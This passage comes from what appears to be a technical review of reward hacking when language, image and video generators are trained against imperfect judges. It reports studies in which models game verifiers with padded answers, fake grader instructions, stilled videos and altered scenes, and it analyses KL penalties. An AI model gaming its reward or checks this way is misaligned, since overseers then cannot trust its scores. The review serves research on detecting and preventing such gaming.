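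Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The model was first trained on a mix of correct, hacked and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

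They prove that the training record alone can't reveal this, because every score, gradient and probability in it would be the same if all the accepted outputs were correct. Outside information helped. When the researchers checked about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 percent of the test answers were correct.

### Which mistake training finds first

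Training may exploit a less serious flaw in a judge before a more serious one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that what matters is a flaw's exposure, which is how often the generator produces the relevant pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose that 4 percent of answers follow pattern A, which the judge accepts 20 percent of the time, and 0.3 percent follow pattern B, which it accepts 90 percent of the time. With 256 answers per training step, A receives about two rewards per step and B about 0.7, so training should find A first.

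Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using seven different judges to grade its answers to mathematics problems. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols, bare assertions of correctness and fake instructions to the grader. The original model almost never produced these (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers added varying amounts of them to the SFT data before running GRPO.

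One of the patterns took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, whereas the one with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to a judge's safety. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9 percent accuracy on an existing test was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in only one run.

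All 12 exploits arose on hard problems, which the model had solved about 17 percent of the time before this training, and none arose on easy problems, which it had solved 76 percent of the time. Group-relative advantages help explain the difference, because a reward counts for more when few other answers in the group receive one. With the judges that were easier to fool, an accepted answer at the start of training had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A low success rate therefore gives the judge more wrong answers to accept by mistake and makes the update from each accepted one larger.

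The runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the study predicts which flaw a model will end up exploiting once the patterns are common enough, not how soon they would become common naturally. Video generators may need less help because they already make objects appear from nowhere, as when Veo 3 produced a new cucumber. A judge that overlooks this would have a flaw with high exposure from the start.

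### How training changes the judge's error rate

A developer who measures the judge's false-positive rate before training measures it on the original generator's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the rate can change even if the judge doesn't. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted wrong sums that were close to the right answer. The model learned to give close answers, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the model had little to learn from the rewards, and its accuracy leveled off.

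A learned judge's training data also cover only some kinds of output. Training the generator can lead it to produce outputs unlike any in those data, and the judge has not learned which of these are bad. VideoScore's drop to near-chance accuracy on videos from newer generators is probably an example, although nobody had trained those generators against VideoScore.

Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a language-model verifier that had no reference answer. As the generator got stronger, the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32 to 83 percent, presumably because a better generator's wrong answers are harder to spot. Such a rise can cancel much of the benefit of a higher success rate. If success rose from 5 to 50 percent while $f$ stayed at 10 percent, the share of failures among rewarded clips would fall from 68 to 10 percent. If $f$ also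 rose to 83 percent, the share would fall only to 48 percent. The cited result did not involve RL, however, and the review treats a similar rise in false positives as only a hypothesis for verifiers that do have a reference answer.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of true quality before most of this work, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label pairs of answers instead. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels and optimized language models against the proxies.

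They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-$n$, the generator writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, without any change to the generator's weights. The other method was RL. To compare the results, they measured how far the output distribution had moved from the original by its KL divergence and defined $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. The change in the gold score followed

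$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimization eats into it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile, the proxy's own score keeps rising.

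Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is just selection on noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both parts are normally distributed around zero, with variances $v_{\text{gold}}$ and $v_{\text{noise}}$. An answer with a proxy score of $a$ then has an expected gold score of

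$$\frac{v_{\text{gold}}}{v_{\text{gold}}+v_{\text{noise}}}\,a.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind can reduce the gain but could never make the gold score fall, so the downturn that Gao and colleagues observed requires errors with more structure, such as the blind spot in the earlier example.

Later work confirmed that quality rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount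 of preference data but did not find a law for its effect.

The effect of the generator's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks after moving about equally far. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the share of hacked outputs fell from 42.6 percent with 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent with 32 billion, but more than half of the largest model's outputs were still worse than the SFT model's. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but neither suggests that a larger generator makes a bad reward safe.

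### What a better grader reveals

Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself a learned judge. Newer experiments use stronger graders to check what training has rewarded. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

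Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share rose by almost the same amount, about 25 points from near 39 percent.

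The high starting figure is an example of the selection effect. Before training, only 10.3 percent of the weak judge's marks on medical answers were credits that the panel's majority rejected. Among new credits, the majority rejected nearly four times that share. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

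The mistakes fell into much the same categories throughout training. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. This suggests that training mostly made the judges' existing kinds of mistakes more frequent rather than producing new kinds. A video judge could similarly credit a hand with pressing a lever when the hand only reached it.

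Even the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. When frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. A more accurate judge can't correct this flaw, because it is in the rubrics themselves.

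All these graders are AI models, which may share blind spots. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid this problem by using a task with an exact answer. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model must then name the features that decided the outcome. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, another program can calculate exactly which features mattered. The true score combines precision, which falls when the model names irrelevant features, and recall, which falls when it misses relevant ones.

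The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model using several deliberately flawed verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every output in the background. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The model's true score was 0.731 before RL. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used for the reward | Worse explanation preferred | True score after RL |
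|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Confuses some similar features | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 4% | 0.82 |
| Measures recall only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 31% | 0.64 |
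| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The verifier that checked only whether the named features were enough did not penalize extra ones, so the model padded its explanations with them. In one case it named eight features when three decided the outcome. In the first run, this verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage because it soon gave every answer full marks, and so provided no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

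The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Training with the verifier that ignored padding gave a final true score 0.22 lower than exact training did in the original experiment, but only 0.02 to 0.10 lower in ten replications with other software, models and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The flaw did almost no damage to the weakest starting model, but more SFT made that model more vulnerable, perhaps because a model must be fairly competent to exploit the flaw.

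### When an imperfect judge is good enough

An imperfect judge can be good enough if it mostly ranks the outputs in a group correctly and its mistakes don't reward a behavior that the generator can learn. Arunkumar and colleagues found two examples. One verifier was missing a rule and gave scores that were far too low, but it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the model trained with it reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. Another verifier used a Claude Haiku model to identify which features an explanation named. It preferred the worse explanation 9 percent of the time, and the model trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with exact scores.

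In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the main case for tolerating noise. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, tested each program by running it, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing up to 20 percent of groups lowered the average test score by less than one point, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20 percent could be almost three points.

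Group-relative advantages explain why the model can tolerate so much noise. Reversing every pass and fail in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so at 20 percent noise it keeps the correct sign and 60 percent of its size. Errors in individual answers do more harm because they scramble the ranking within a group. At 10 percent noise, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing individual answers lowered it to 0.864.

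Natural mistakes can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some wrong programs through. False positives made up 8.8 percent of rewarded answers, and about half of those were actually wrong. The leaky tests gave the model 8.4 points more training reward than stricter ones, but Gupta and Joshi report that they did not affect accuracy on new problems and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the model probably had no general trick to learn.

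When Plesner and colleagues replaced program execution with an AI judge, the results depended heavily on the judge's quality. The model started at 0.487 and reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The weaker judge was therefore useful for a while, provided that someone could tell when to stop training.

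This favorable evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. One of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Some of the apparent tolerance of noise may therefore be specific to Qwen models. In one study, a Qwen model did nearly as well as usual when 40 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, but a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent.

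Random reversals are also a poor model of how a VLM misjudges video. Weng and Huang's judges often failed to tell correct sequences from ones that went wrong only in the middle. A judge with that weakness would tend to reward the same kind of failure in every group, so its errors would not cancel out.

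## How image and video generators have gamed their judges

Most of the experiments described so far that trained a model against a flawed judge used language models, and a program could often count their mistakes. Image and video generators have also exploited their judges, but finding out what went wrong usually requires looking at the outputs or applying a second score. What the generators learned to produce depended mainly on what each judge failed to measure.

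### Moving confidently the wrong way

Liu and colleagues trained Wan-R1 with a rule-based checker, but they also tried using a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judge instead. The VLM received each clip with a prompt describing the rules of the maze, wrote a step-by-step analysis and gave a score. The table compares the results on regular mazes, measured by the object tracker.

| Training | Exact match | Goal reached | Route correct before first mistake |
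|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| SFT, then RL with the VLM | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| SFT, then RL with the rule-based checker | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

RL with the VLM's reward made the generator worse at solving mazes. On about 72 test mazes, the number of perfect routes fell from 24 to 8. The ball moved smoothly along plausible but wrong routes, and the VLM gave these clips high scores. Liu and colleagues think the VLM was responding to a clearly visible ball, a smooth path and apparent progress toward a goal.

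The judge also missed faults in the picture itself. In one example, it gave a perfect 1.0 to a clip with visible glitches and wrote that there were "no glitches, noise, or artifacts present". Written reasoning helped several of Weng and Huang's larger judges with puzzle videos, but it evidently didn't help enough here.

Liu and colleagues don't report how the judge's average score changed during training, so the evidence for reward hacking is the fall in accuracy and examples of failures that scored well. They also tried only one small VLM. Still, a merely uninformative reward probably wouldn't have cut exact matches by two-thirds.

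A similar failure occurred in robotics, and this example includes the reward curve missing from the previous one. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a task called Assemble-Nut, using only a VLM's judgments of success or failure as the reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the simulator's record of true success showed that the arm never completed the task. The VLM tended to label attempts successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked the object up.

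To measure this on another task, placing a can, they cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at successive moments. The VLM accepted every clip in which the task was finished and 26.1 percent of the others. If a learner succeeded in 5 percent of its attempts and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 83 percent of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Assemble-Nut was an extreme case, though. Robots trained with the same kind of judge learned some other tasks, including putting a lid on a real pot, but less reliably than with a better reward.

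The simulated arm earned its reward by doing part of the job. It has to obey the simulator's physics, so it can't pass the nut through a solid object or make a second nut appear. A video generator can also earn reward by doing part of the job, but it can draw physically impossible events too.

### Is video more exposed than text?

Liu and colleagues conclude that learned judges are more vulnerable with video than with text, because video is continuous, has far more dimensions and is harder to verify than discrete text. In their survey of video generation, Li and colleagues also describe reward hacking as especially pronounced in video, because the reward has to cover several competing goals over a long clip.

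Wan-R1 includes no text experiment, so it can't establish the comparison between text and video. The argument is also flawed because ease of verification depends on the verifier as well as the medium. A program can easily check a mathematics answer against a known number, and it can check a maze clip fairly easily by tracking the ball. The fair comparison is between learned judges of text and learned judges of video.

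Learned judges of text can fail in much the same way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a language model on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that scored answers from 1 to 5 and had the correct answer in its prompt. Without regularization, the generator learned to add excessive brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early.

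Performance can also collapse when the output is discrete. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent, a steeper fall than Wan-R1's, although the SFT data already contained the exploit. Weng and Huang's judges still did poorly on the middle of a sequence when they received a written list of events instead of frames, so reading pixels isn't always a judge's main difficulty.

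Two better reasons to expect more trouble with video in practice are that exact checks are scarcer and that video generators already make exploitable mistakes of the kind Lyu and colleagues had to plant in their language model's training data. The claim is therefore plausible for current systems, but nobody has shown that the medium itself makes a learned judge easier to fool.

### Vivid colors, simple scenes and extra limbs

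Comparing different kinds of reward takes fewer resources with images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B, an open image generator, with four reward set-ups. Janus-Pro builds a picture from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, which is another reason to doubt that continuous outputs are the main cause of the problem.

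| Reward | What it scores | How the images changed |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color, with less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asked for | Simpler scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal language model thinks the image matches the prompt | Simpler scenes centered on the objects |
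| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both preference and objects | Steadier gains, but still oversaturated |

These changes follow fairly directly from the rewards. People often like bright pictures, so a model of their preferences can overvalue brightness. An object detector probably finds a chair more easily in an empty room than in a crowded one, and the rest of the room adds nothing to the score.

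Hong and colleagues noticed the problem by tracking eight scores over about 3,000 training steps and looking at the images. Each reward mainly raised scores of its own kind. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered scores for preference and visual quality, while training on HPS lowered scores for getting the requested objects right. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Three scores not used as rewards, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not improve consistently in any run.

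Structural faults appeared under all four set-ups, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one structurally faulty image for the same prompt.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy, with ties as half |
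|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

The accuracies range from 39 to 68 percent, where guessing would give 50, but they reflect two different weaknesses. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, which does nothing to discourage the extra limb. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA rated the faulty image higher in about 60 percent of pairs, and training on such a score could encourage faults.

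Hong and colleagues may overstate what RL did when they treat the structural faults as a universal form of reward hacking. On WISE, a separate benchmark, the realism score rose under all four rewards, from 0.355 for the original model to between 0.410 and 0.481. Many of the deformities may therefore be faults that the small generator already had and the rewards failed to correct. The oversaturated color is better evidence of hacking, because there the reward rose as the pictures moved away from what people want.

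Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found the problem through disagreement between scores. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo using only the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits its caption. After 100 steps, the scores had hardly changed. After 400, the CLIP score had risen 7.27 percent, and the score from ICT, a newer reward model, had risen 6.16 percent. The scores from HPS and HP, two models of human preference, had fallen 2.78 and 4.38 percent, which a developer who checked only CLIP and ICT would have missed.

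Ba and colleagues argue that weak reward models are easier to hack, but their results only partly support this. CLIP predicts people's choices between images 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for HPS, 87.6 for ICT and 88.5 for HP. After training on ICT, 10.17 percent of images scored worse than the original model's on all four measures, compared with 9.07 percent after CLIP, 4.11 after HP and 3.06 after HPS. As with Lyu and colleagues' judges of mathematics, accuracy on existing examples poorly predicted what happened in training.

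### Judges that read latents

Turning a latent into frames takes a lot of memory and compute, so some developers train a judge to score the latent directly. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge for Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small video generator. The judge converts features from one of the generator's own layers into a score. The team trained it on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and then used its gradients to update the generator through the last denoising step.

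With no other constraint, the judge's score approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. A second version added the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos as an anchor, which slowed the damage but didn't prevent it.

| Update, with the anchor | Judge's score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
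|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns come from VBench. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test clips with clear motion. Its fall from 68.06 to 27.78 means that 20 of the 72 clips had clear motion, down from 49. A developer who watched only the judge's score and subject consistency would have seen steady improvement.

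Su and colleagues trace the failure to what they call distributional escape. At update 500, the judge gave generated latents an average score of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. In a plot of the features behind these scores, the generated clips formed a cluster separate from the real videos. Only 1.3 percent of a clip's nearest neighbors came from the other group. The judge had been trained to compare real videos with one another, and its training data included no examples showing that clips in this new region were bad.

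They give three reasons why this happens so fast with latents. Latents are continuous, so tiny changes can raise the score. The generator's output reaches the judge without passing through a decoder. And the gradient passes through only one denoising step and the layers that the judge and generator share. The failure is also easy to miss, because people don't normally look at half-denoised latents. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment has no matching run with a judge that scores frames, so it can't show how much each one matters.

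The size of the effect is also uncertain. Another set of results for a frozen judge at update 500 shows almost no loss of motion but a much larger fall in imaging quality, to 60.01. The plotted reward with the anchor has no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, so the rise from 0.636 to 0.742 seems less certain than the decline in the videos.

Training against a judge that reads latents doesn't always make the generator collapse quickly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trained an image generator against a latent judge for 150 steps, and PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose along with the reward. In longer runs, the generator began to add objects that didn't belong, and its style drifted. The paper also warns that a latent judge may underweight faults that show up only in the pixels.

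### Clips that stop moving

The loss of motion in Su and colleagues' experiment is the best-documented exploit specific to video. A generator can make many visible mistakes when it renders movement, such as a hand that changes shape or a background that flickers. A nearly still clip avoids most of these mistakes, so a judge that looks for them may rate the clip as clean.

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this bias directly. They took clips from video-editing models and made three versions of each with less motion. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the third repeated the first frame throughout. They then used each score to rank the original clip and its three altered versions. A judge choosing at random would rank an altered version first 75 percent of the time.

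| Score | Altered version ranked first |
|---|---|
| Composite of text match, similarity to the source and consistency over time | 97% |
| The same composite without consistency over time | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | 22% |

VideoReward's overall score seems to choose between the original clip and a version with less motion at close to chance, while its motion-quality score strongly favors the version with less motion. Yet the annotators who supplied its training data were supposed to consider whether a clip had enough movement. Perhaps the stiller clip in the pairs they compared usually had fewer flaws, so the judge learned to rate less movement as higher motion quality. By contrast, 25 human raters chose the original over the mildest alteration in 96 percent of votes.

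The bias also affected training. When Li and colleagues used gradients from the composite score to fine-tune an editing model called UniVideo, motion fell by 61 percent in clips that originally had real motion. The match to the text improved at the same time, so the text-match score would not have shown the problem. They found it by measuring optical flow, which estimates how far things move between frames.

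But training on a biased judge doesn't always make videos still. Training another model, CogVideoX-2b, on the same composite increased its motion by 19 percent, though that test used only eight source videos. Training it on VideoScore instead cut its motion by 42 percent. Picking the best of several ordinary UniVideo outputs caused no comparable loss of motion, presumably because none of them was frozen.

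The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in a production-scale model, which became more static when HPSv3, an image-preference model, was its only reward. HPSv3 scores frames one at a time, so it can't reward movement, and it may penalize a clip whose content changes. For instance, if the caption says that a man opens a door and leaves, the last frames may match it poorly because he is gone. The developers limited this penalty by averaging only the best-scoring 30 percent of frames when they measured text match, and they added a separate reward for motion.

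*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) found that generators took shortcuts when the reward combined several scores, and that the scores became worse at telling clips apart as training went on. A generator can raise the total by improving whichever score is easiest to improve. For example, it can easily improve consistency by keeping a clip still.

### Changing the scene to fit the answer

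A video generator controls the surroundings as well as the action, so it can satisfy a request by changing the surroundings, as with the new arch in *World Model Self-Distillation*. A judge that samples a few frames can easily accept such a video, because each frame may look reasonable by itself.

Rule-based checkers can have the same blind spot. The exact-match and precision terms in Wan-R1's reward use only the ball's position, so they can give full marks to a clip in which the generator removes walls. Liu and colleagues counter this with the fidelity term,

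$$R_{\mathrm{MF}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{C_m}{N_m}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of frames checked, $N_m$ is the number of background pixels compared in frame $m$, and $C_m$ is the number of those pixels that differ from the first frame by more than a set threshold. A maze that stays the same throughout scores 1.

This penalizes large changes heavily but small ones very little. Suppose a wall covering 2 percent of the background disappears for half the clip. Fidelity falls by 0.01, and because its weight in the reward is 0.2, the total falls by only 0.002. One more correct step on a ten-step route adds 0.05 through the precision term, 25 times as much. If removing the wall let the generator get one more step right, its total reward would still rise. A stricter checker could fail any clip in which a wall moved, but it might also fail correct clips because of camera shake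 or a slight change in brightness.

After training, fidelity rose slightly or stayed about the same on four of the five puzzle types. It fell on the fifth, Sokoban, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. They also don't measure how often walls disappeared without the term, so although the term should help in principle, the results give weaker evidence that it does.

### The same clip again and again

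Some exploits are visible only when outputs are compared, but judges normally score each output separately. A generator is therefore not penalized for producing the same street, camera angle and evening light every time it is asked for a street scene. If that version scores slightly higher than the alternatives, group-relative training keeps making it more common.

In their survey of this kind of training, Liu, He and Li describe generators that converge on the styles, compositions and colors their reward models score highly. One method in the survey, DiverseGRPO, gives a bonus to images that differ from most of their group. It raised a standard measure of variety by 13 to 18 percent without reducing image quality, which suggests that at least some of the sameness had not improved quality.

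Whether less variety is a failure depends on the task. If a maze has one best route, the generator should produce much the same path every time, and RL is supposed to make that path more common. When many different clips could satisfy a prompt, a developer has to generate several from that prompt and compare them to see what variety training has removed.

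## Keeping the generator close to a reference model

A generator that has learned to game its judge usually makes clips that it seldom made before training, such as motionless scenes. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the generator from before RL, called the reference model. They subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the generator's outputs move further from the reference model's. This limits some exploits, but it also makes the generator slower to learn anything else that the reference model rarely did.

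### Where the penalty leads

Let $p$ be the trained generator's distribution over clips for one prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the standard objective, which for a whole clip $y$ is

$$J_\beta(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\tilde R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

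The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it is large when $p$ often produces clips that $p_{\text{ref}}$ almost never does. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact optimum. Define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\tilde R(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

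$$J_\beta(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $p=p^*$. Training to the end would therefore multiply each clip's original probability by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$ and rescale. For any two clips,

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(y_1)-\tilde R(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

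Suppose the reference model produces a real solution with probability 0.2 and a gamed video with probability 0.001. The judge scores the real solution 0.6 and the gamed one 0.9. At $\beta=0.1$, the gamed video's higher score multiplies its relative probability by $e^3$, or about 20, which leaves it a tenth as likely as the real solution. At $\beta=0.03$, the factor is $e^{10}$, and the gamed video becomes about 110 times as likely as the real solution. The two are equally likely at $\beta=0.3/\ln 200$, or about 0.057.

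The result depends heavily on how often the reference model already produced the exploit. The next table repeats the calculation for gamed videos that make up 5 percent of the reference model's clips.

| β | Gamed clips per real solution, if 0.1% of reference clips are gamed | Gamed clips per real solution, if 5% are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 101 |
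| 0.03 | 110 | about 5,500 |

For the more common exploit, the real solution moves ahead of the gamed video when $\beta$ rises above about 0.22. If the reference model made the gamed video as often as the real solution, no value of $\beta$ would put the real solution ahead. This is a weakness for video generators, which already make objects appear from nowhere without RL.

The optimum depends on the reference probability and the proxy reward, but not on the true reward. If the rare clip scoring 0.9 is the correct solution and the common clip scoring 0.6 is a half-finished attempt, the arithmetic is the same, and at $\beta=0.1$ the correct solution ends up a tenth as likely as the half-finished one. Elicitation mostly aims to make rare successes common, and the penalty limits this as much as it limits rare exploits.

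A large difference in score between successes and failures reduces the conflict. If an exact checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference model succeeds 1 percent of the time, the optimal generator succeeds 99.6 percent of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Its success rate falls to 60 percent at 0.2 and to 22 percent at 0.3. A moderate penalty therefore still allows a high success rate when a checker scores successes far above failures, but it holds the rate down when a judge scores them only slightly higher.

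Values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In the units of the original score, this is roughly the same as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. For the carrot clips with scores of 0.92 and 0.90, a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.00035, which barely restrains the drift toward warm lighting. When He and colleagues removed the division from an image run that had no penalty, the score from HPSv3, which was not used in training, rose only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original model's 9.70.

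### A penalty for each denoising step

A flow model can't easily compute the probability of a finished clip, so the training program applies the penalty to each denoising step. With noise added to the sampler, the trained generator and the reference model each give a Gaussian distribution for the next latent. The two Gaussians differ only in their means, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The log-ratio of their densities has the same form as the one GRPO uses to compare the current generator with its previous version.

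Averaged over latents drawn around $\mu_\theta$, the contribution of the noise cancels and only the squared distance between the centers remains:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}.$$

For a latent with one number and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, moving the center 0.02 away from the reference adds a penalty of 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02. To compute this penalty, the program runs the frozen reference model on the same latent, which requires one more pass through a large network.

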